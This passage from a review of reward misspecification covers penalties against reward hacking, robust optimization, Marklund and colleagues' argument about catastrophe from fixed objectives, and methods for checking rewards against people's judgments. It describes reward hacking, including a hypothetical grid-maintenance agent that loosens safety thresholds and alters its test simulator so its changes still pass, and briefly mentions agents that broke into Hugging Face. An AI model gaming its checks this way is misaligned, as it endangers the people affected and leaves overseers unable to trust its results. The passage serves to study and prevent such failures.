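*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the base model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward overrates it by 10,000 points. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 100 points of reward on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The quality of its other answers is unchanged.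 If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

The usual penalty also compares the agent's actions with the base policy's in each situation, but not how often each policy reaches that situation. In the insulin simulation, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step receives only a small penalty, even though the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for agents that take many steps.

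### What the penalty costs

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used. They reversed the roles in the insulin simulation, so that the patient's health was the true objective and the proxy favoured low cost. The table gives median true returns, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher numbers are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward | Share of possible gain |
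|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

The last column shows the improvement from training on the penalized proxy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward. The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulations, but in the COVID-19 simulation it also prevented most of the possible improvement. Penalties on actions alone produced almost no improvement in that simulation and made the insulin policy slightly worse than the base policy.

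These figures are also favourable because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return. Designers who can't measure the true return could not choose the strength this way.

The penalty has this drawback because it doesn't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare improvement, as the small example shows. Suppose C is worth +10 instead of −10. The correlation rises to 0.90, which allows a weaker penalty, but the best penalized policy still picks C only about 0.7% of the time. Its average true value is 1.06, whereas always picking C would give 10.

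For sepsis, a penalty for departing from doctors' usual doses would be a reasonable limit. A dose that doctors almost never give might be better than the usual one, but finding out would require a clinical trial. In care management, a penalty for departing from the base policy could do harm. If that policy were the existing ranking by cost, staying close to it would preserve the unfairness that the health system needed to correct.

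### Preparing for the worst matching reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose a more cautious method. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Their method considers all of them and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. With z for the proxy gain in standard deviations, their guarantee is

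(gain in true return) / σ_R ≥ r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

In the original example, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.42 points for always picking B, compared with 0.28 under the earlier bound. For always picking C, it gives a loss of 10.5, which equals the actual loss.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. The new policy must again avoid anything the base policy never does, because the worst-case reward for such actions has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues say that no principled way of choosing r exists yet. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

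Preparing for every matching reward can make a policy too cautious, because some of them are absurd. A second version of the method is therefore limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This also shows designers which features the policy is most vulnerable to. But it loses some of its advantage when designers leave out a feature of the true reward, as they often did in the driving rewards.

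In simulations, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The lead on worst-case return is unsurprising because the new method trains for it. A more practical finding is that the earlier method undertrained the neural network that estimates how far a policy has departed from the base policy, so the policy still reached situations that the base policy never did. Training the network for longer greatly reduced this.

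### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the problem could become far worse with extremely capable systems. The paper studies objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages occur when safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes leave the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this, because its changes would never be accepted.

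Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They count how much information about the true objective, in bits, a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above a chosen safety threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here, p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary objective would produce. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must also identify many alternatives.

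The result depends heavily on the numbers, and the ones given here are illustrative rather than measured. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective would produce about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

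The proof also makes several strong assumptions:

- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never update it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for the proxy.
- Which outcomes the agent can reach has no connection with how good they are.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday, so a little information about people's wishes can rule out many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that the requirement stays large if all the outcomes in a group are about equally hard to reach. But if a group is broad and varied, such as every outcome in which the grid works and nobody is hurt, a capable agent could probably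 reach at least one of them, and the factor 1/p would be small.

None of the seven cases tests this argument directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face come closest, since they needed considerable skill to do harm. But developers usually stop training and then deploy a fixed system, which may not pursue its training reward at all. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work.

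Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can help. If some of the initially equivalent policies are better than others, then for any nonzero amount of information, there is a proxy containing that much information and a limit on optimization that together improve on the starting point. The proof does not give designers a way to find either one, and a tighter limit also reduces how much good the agent can do. They therefore suggest updating the objective as the agent works, by letting people correct the agent and having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem does not cover objectives that change this way, so it remains open whether such updates would prevent a catastrophe.

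## Checking a reward against what its principals want

Designers can find some errors in a reward before training by comparing its scores with people's judgments. Other errors appear only in the trained system's decisions, or when people start to act on those decisions. Checks before training are safe and take few resources, but they can't show whether the trained system helps anyone.

The eight checks for driving rewards and the screen for marketing proxies belong to the early stage. The other early methods measure how well a reward agrees with people or with another reward, learn a reward's weights from people's choices, or look for situations the designer didn't consider.

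### Ranking whole trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The designers calculate the return of each one, rank them by return, and compare the two rankings pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

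P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

Suppose four patients arrive in intensive care in the same condition. The reward gives 20 points for survival and subtracts 1 point for every four-hour block with an abnormal blood result.

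| Patient history | Doctors' rank | Abnormal blocks | Return | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers quickly | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Survives after a long illness | 2 | 30 | −10 | 3 |
| Dies on the second day | 3 | 8 | −8 | 2 |
| Dies after a long decline | 4 | 25 | −25 | 4 |

Four histories make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the pair they disagree on, the reward ranks a death above a survival. A reward that reversed only the two deaths would also score 0.67, even if the doctors had hardly any preference between them. Designers therefore need to read the list of reversed pairs as well as the coefficient. They could also agree in advance on pairs that no acceptable reward may reverse.

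An undiscounted reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death would tie the two survivors with each other and the two deaths with each other. It would score 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82, which is higher than 0.67, but it does not distinguish between survivors.

People can also rank gambles. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Ranking only these three outcomes gives a perfect coefficient of 1. They then add a gamble, a car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would not, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. Without the gamble, the designers would not have learned that the reward encourages too much risk.

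Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. If their starts differ, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair without changing any decision. For example, if healthier patients start with a potential of 10 and sicker ones with 0, shaping takes 10 points from every healthier patient's return.

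The trajectories must also be varied enough to expose a fault in the reward. If none of the four patients had kidney damage, the doctors' ranking could not show that the reward ignores it. Muslimani and colleagues collected varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test problem, a small grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200. Checking a reward for an intensive care unit might require many more than 12.

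They tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience with reinforcement learning. Participants chose the better of two rewards for an agent that searches a 4 × 4 grid for food and water and should spend as little time hungry as possible. When they saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they chose the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% with a plot of the two rankings added. Participants also reported less mental effort.

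The improvement is large, but the "expert" was the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, which also determined which agents were better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient when the ranking is right, but not that doctors or patients can produce such a ranking. Its timings also leave out the time needed to make one.

### Distances between reward functions

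Designers can also compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step rewrites each reward in a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. These averages cancel any potential-based shaping. The second step takes a sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is

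D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance that EPIC uses is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number or the addition of a constant. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the reward with a potential is at distance 0 from the original, but the reward with a bonus for every rise is at a distance greater than 0.

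The distance between a proxy and the true reward depends on the sample used to measure it. In the example of Goodhart's law, the proxy gave its highest score to a harmful option that is currently chosen once in a thousand decisions. The distance is 0.33 when the three options are weighted by how often each is currently chosen. When they are weighted equally, it is 0.95, and the proxy looks almost like the opposite of the true reward.

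Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much true return a system can lose by training on the wrong one. The proof requires the sample to give enough weight to every transition that the best policies under either reward would make, so they recommend a broad sample. But a broad sample can include transitions that never occur in practice, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward learned from data may be inaccurate for them.

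*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards that account for how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a drug works half the time. One reward gives 10 points when the drug works and 0 when it fails, and another gives 5 points for every dose. Every policy earns the same average under both, so the STARC distance between them is 0, but the EPIC distance is not. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance also guarantees a small worst-case loss. A large one guarantees that a large loss is possible, whereas a large EPIC distance does not.

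*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to read a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. The distance between almost any two rewards is close to 0.5, so 0.5 means that the rewards are unrelated, not that one is half right.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in artificial problems with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from training on the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in a simulation of a robot arm. The four alternative rewards came out in the expected order, but the estimated distance to an equivalent reward was 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance was 0.

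Both methods need a reference reward. To measure how far a hospital's reward is from what patients want, the designers would need a reward function that correctly represents those wants, and they could then train on that instead. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Similarity is weak evidence if the rewards share an omission, because ten rewards that all ignore kidney damage could be very close together.

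Distances between reward functions are more useful for checking revisions. If a designer adds a term meant only for shaping, the distance between the old reward and the new one should be 0.

### Learning weights from imagined trajectories

People usually need trajectories to compare before they can say which they prefer, and collecting bad ones can be dangerous or expensive. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that uses imagined trajectories instead.

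In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and the available data, and write a short list of measurable features with a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, the features might be the number of people in critical condition and the number of days of lockdown. In the second stage, the software makes up pairs of outcomes within those ranges, and a person or a language model chooses one outcome from each pair. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights fitted to the choices.

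Suppose someone prefers 100 critical cases and 60 days of lockdown to 200 critical cases and 30 days. They accept 30 more days to avoid 100 cases, so a case must weigh more than 0.3 days of lockdown. The next pair might offer 100 cases and 60 days against 200 cases and 10 days, which tests whether a case weighs more than 0.5 days. The software picks pairs for which the predicted choice varies most across the weights that are still possible, and the two options in each pair differ in at most two features.

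Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards. They measured success by the trajectory alignment coefficient between the learned reward and a known true one. In one insulin test, a language model given a realistic description of the goal averaged 0.27 when it wrote the reward directly and 0.85 when it answered EARS's questions. A far more detailed description did not help direct writing, which scored 0.21. EARS did worse than direct writing in one of the traffic tests.

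Every answer in these experiments came from a known reward or a language model, and a language model also wrote the goal descriptions from the true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people can judge imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. EARS also can't repair an omission in the first stage, so if kidney damage is not on the list of features, no question will cover it.

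### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, but the system may later encounter others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only these terrains. The robot later meets lava, which the designer forgot. The method considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if each were the true one:

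P(written reward | true reward, test maps) ∝ exp(β × true return on the test maps)

The true return here is what the robot would score under the true reward if it followed the written reward on the test maps. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Because the test maps have no lava, true rewards that give lava −100, 0 or +100 points all fit the evidence equally well.

Suppose these three values are equally likely and crossing the lava saves 4 points of travel. On average, the lava is worth 0, so a robot that plans for the average will cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards instead. Under the worst one, crossing loses 96 points overall, so the robot goes around.

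In simulations, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer the plausible rewards from the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out how uncertain it should be.

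The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and that the written reward works reasonably well in the situations the designer tested. If designers of a dosing system test it on patients with kidney damage and still leave kidney damage out of the reward, the method will treat the omission as evidence that they don't mind the damage.

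The first tests of inverse reward design had no human participants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, then used inverse reward design to combine the rewards. They tested this with 30 people in a grid world, and in a planning task for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments at once, and the shortfall in true return in new environments was 69.8% smaller. But in the grid-world study, the researchers showed participants the correct path, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted.

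*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the method to search for faults in a reward. The software looks for road layouts where the plausible true rewards would lead a car to drive in different ways, and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In a simplified driving simulation, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, it found difficult situations and improved the reward faster than waiting for failures to turn up. It can propose only situations that the simulator can produce.

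### The evidence ladder for healthcare

A reward can pass all these checks and still produce a system that harms patients, because the data are poor or doctors use the advice in unexpected ways. Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare system in six steps:

1. *Formulation*: Do the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense?
2. *Identification*: Can the records show which treatments caused which outcomes?
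3. *Estimation*: Does the new policy appear to improve outcomes?
4. *Stress testing*: Does the result survive plausible changes in the assumptions?
5. *Prospective study*: Does the system help when people use it?
6. *Lifecycle*: Does it continue to help?

Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third step. Later steps don't replace earlier ones. Many health systems were already using the care-management score even though its target failed the first step. Zhao's ladder is drawn from a literature review, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow it build safer systems. It still helps show what evidence a claim lacks. The AI Clinician's evidence, for example, came mostly from the third and fourth steps.

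Five methods from the later steps can reveal faults in the reward:

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Several retrained policies | A policy that depends on a disputed number | Outcomes that no version of the reward includes |
| Independent outcomes | Data kept out of the reward | Harm that the reward ignores | Harm that nobody measures |
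| Silent trial | Live data, with the advice hidden from staff | Odd or dangerous recommendations | Effects on staff and patients |
| Randomized trial | Many patients and a comparison group | Whether the system changes outcomes | Rare or late harm |
| Monitoring | Continuing records and someone to act on them | Changes after launch | What would have happened without the system |

One way to check a reward is to change its weights and see whether the best plan changes. In the earlier example, the best plan switched from cautious to brisk once the reward deducted more than 1 point for each day in hospital. A hospital that can't say whether to deduct 0.5 points or 2 has not decided which plan it wants. Zhao recommends reporting the range of weights over which a policy remains acceptable. Designers should also vary the discount and the definition of the outcome, and judge all the resulting policies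 on the same set of outcomes.

A dosing system rewarded for survival might be checked against independent outcomes, such as dialysis after three months, return to hospital, and patients' own accounts of their recovery. It is best to choose these outcomes before training, so that nobody can pick the ones that look good, and to report them separately for different groups of patients. They matter even in a randomized experiment, because a test that measures approval, like OpenAI's A/B test, can miss flattery.

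In a silent trial, the system receives live patient data and records its recommendations, but staff don't see them. Reviewers can then compare the advice with what doctors did and look for dangerous doses. Finding none gives limited reassurance, because even if 1,000 independent recommendations include no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A silent trial also can't show whether following the advice would have helped.

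In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients or hospitals use the system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group. When the system sends phone messages, researchers can randomize every decision, as in HeartSteps, and learn much more from each participant. To test the reward itself, they could compare two systems that differ only in their rewards.

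Zhao advises tracking the system's recommendations after launch, along with how often staff override them, the quality of the data and the outcomes for each group. A sudden rise in recommended vasopressors might come from sicker patients, a new blood-pressure monitor or a software fault. The hospital should decide beforehand what change will trigger a review or a return to the previous system.

### When principals disagree

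All these methods become harder to use when the principals want different things. Suppose a system recommends when patients should leave hospital, and the designers can train it to follow one of three policies. Doctors, hospital managers and a patients' council each score every policy from 0 to 10. A score below 4 means the group can't accept the policy.

| Policy | Doctors | Managers | Patients' council | Average |
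|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast discharge | 9 | 10 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Slow discharge | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.7 |

Fast discharge has the highest average, although the patients' council can't accept it. If the council lowered its score to 0, the average would be 6.3, still the highest. A designer who saw only the averages would not know that anyone had objected.

Other ways of combining the same scores lead to different policies:

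| Rule | Policy chosen | Who can't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fast | Patients' council |
| Half the weight on patients, a quarter on each other group | Slow | Managers |
| Exclude any policy with a score below 4, then take the best average | Medium | Nobody |
| One vote each for a favourite | Fast | Patients' council |
| One vote each for every acceptable policy | Medium | Nobody |

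Anyone can see and dispute explicit weights, but they can't solve this problem, because no set of weights gives the medium policy the highest score outright. Using fast discharge for three in every seven patients and slow discharge for the other four would give average scores of 6.7 for doctors and 6 for each of the other groups, at least as high as the medium policy's score for every group. Whatever the weights, either fast or slow discharge must therefore score at least as high as medium. Except in a tie, a system trained on a weighted sum of these scores would choose fast or slow discharge, each of which some group rejects.

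Weights also work only if the groups use the scale in the same way. If managers give 10 to anything they like and doctors rarely go above 7, the managers have more influence than their weight was meant to give them.

A constraint protects the group that objects, and here it leads to the only policy that everyone can accept. But a constraint can also rule out every policy. If the doctors refused anything below 7, they would rule out medium and slow discharge, and the patients' council would still rule out fast. Groups also have a reason to exaggerate their objections if objecting gives them a veto. Someone therefore has to decide which groups may veto a policy and on what grounds. A veto for patients facing serious harm is easier to defend than one for managers facing a small loss.

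Voting on favourites or rankings avoids the need for a common scale, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Two groups with a mild preference can outvote one that faces serious harm. The result also depends on who counts as a group, since a separate vote for nurses could change it. Rankings can also produce a cycle. If one group ranks the policies fast, medium, slow; a second ranks them medium, slow, fast; and a third ranks them slow, fast, medium, then each policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Letting each group vote for every policy it finds acceptable avoids this cycle and favours compromise, but each group has to be honest about what it can accept.

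Zhao advises against reporting a single weighted return when the trade-off is in dispute. Researchers can instead report the outcomes for each group and show every policy that no other policy beats on all counts, which in this example means all three. This would leave the choice to the people responsible for it and show them who gains and who loses.

Zhao also warns that when a language model turns a programme's goals into a reward, its fluent text can obscure disagreement, and asks for a record that links each stakeholder's statement to a term or constraint in the reward.

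Averaging the trajectory alignment coefficient across groups can hide disagreement too. A reward that ranks the policies fast, medium, slow has a coefficient of +1 with the doctors, +1 with the managers and −1 with the patients' council. The reward reverses all of the council's preferences, but the average is 0.33, which looks like modest agreement. Designers should therefore calculate the coefficient separately for each group. Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with only one expert ranking and plan to study several experts.
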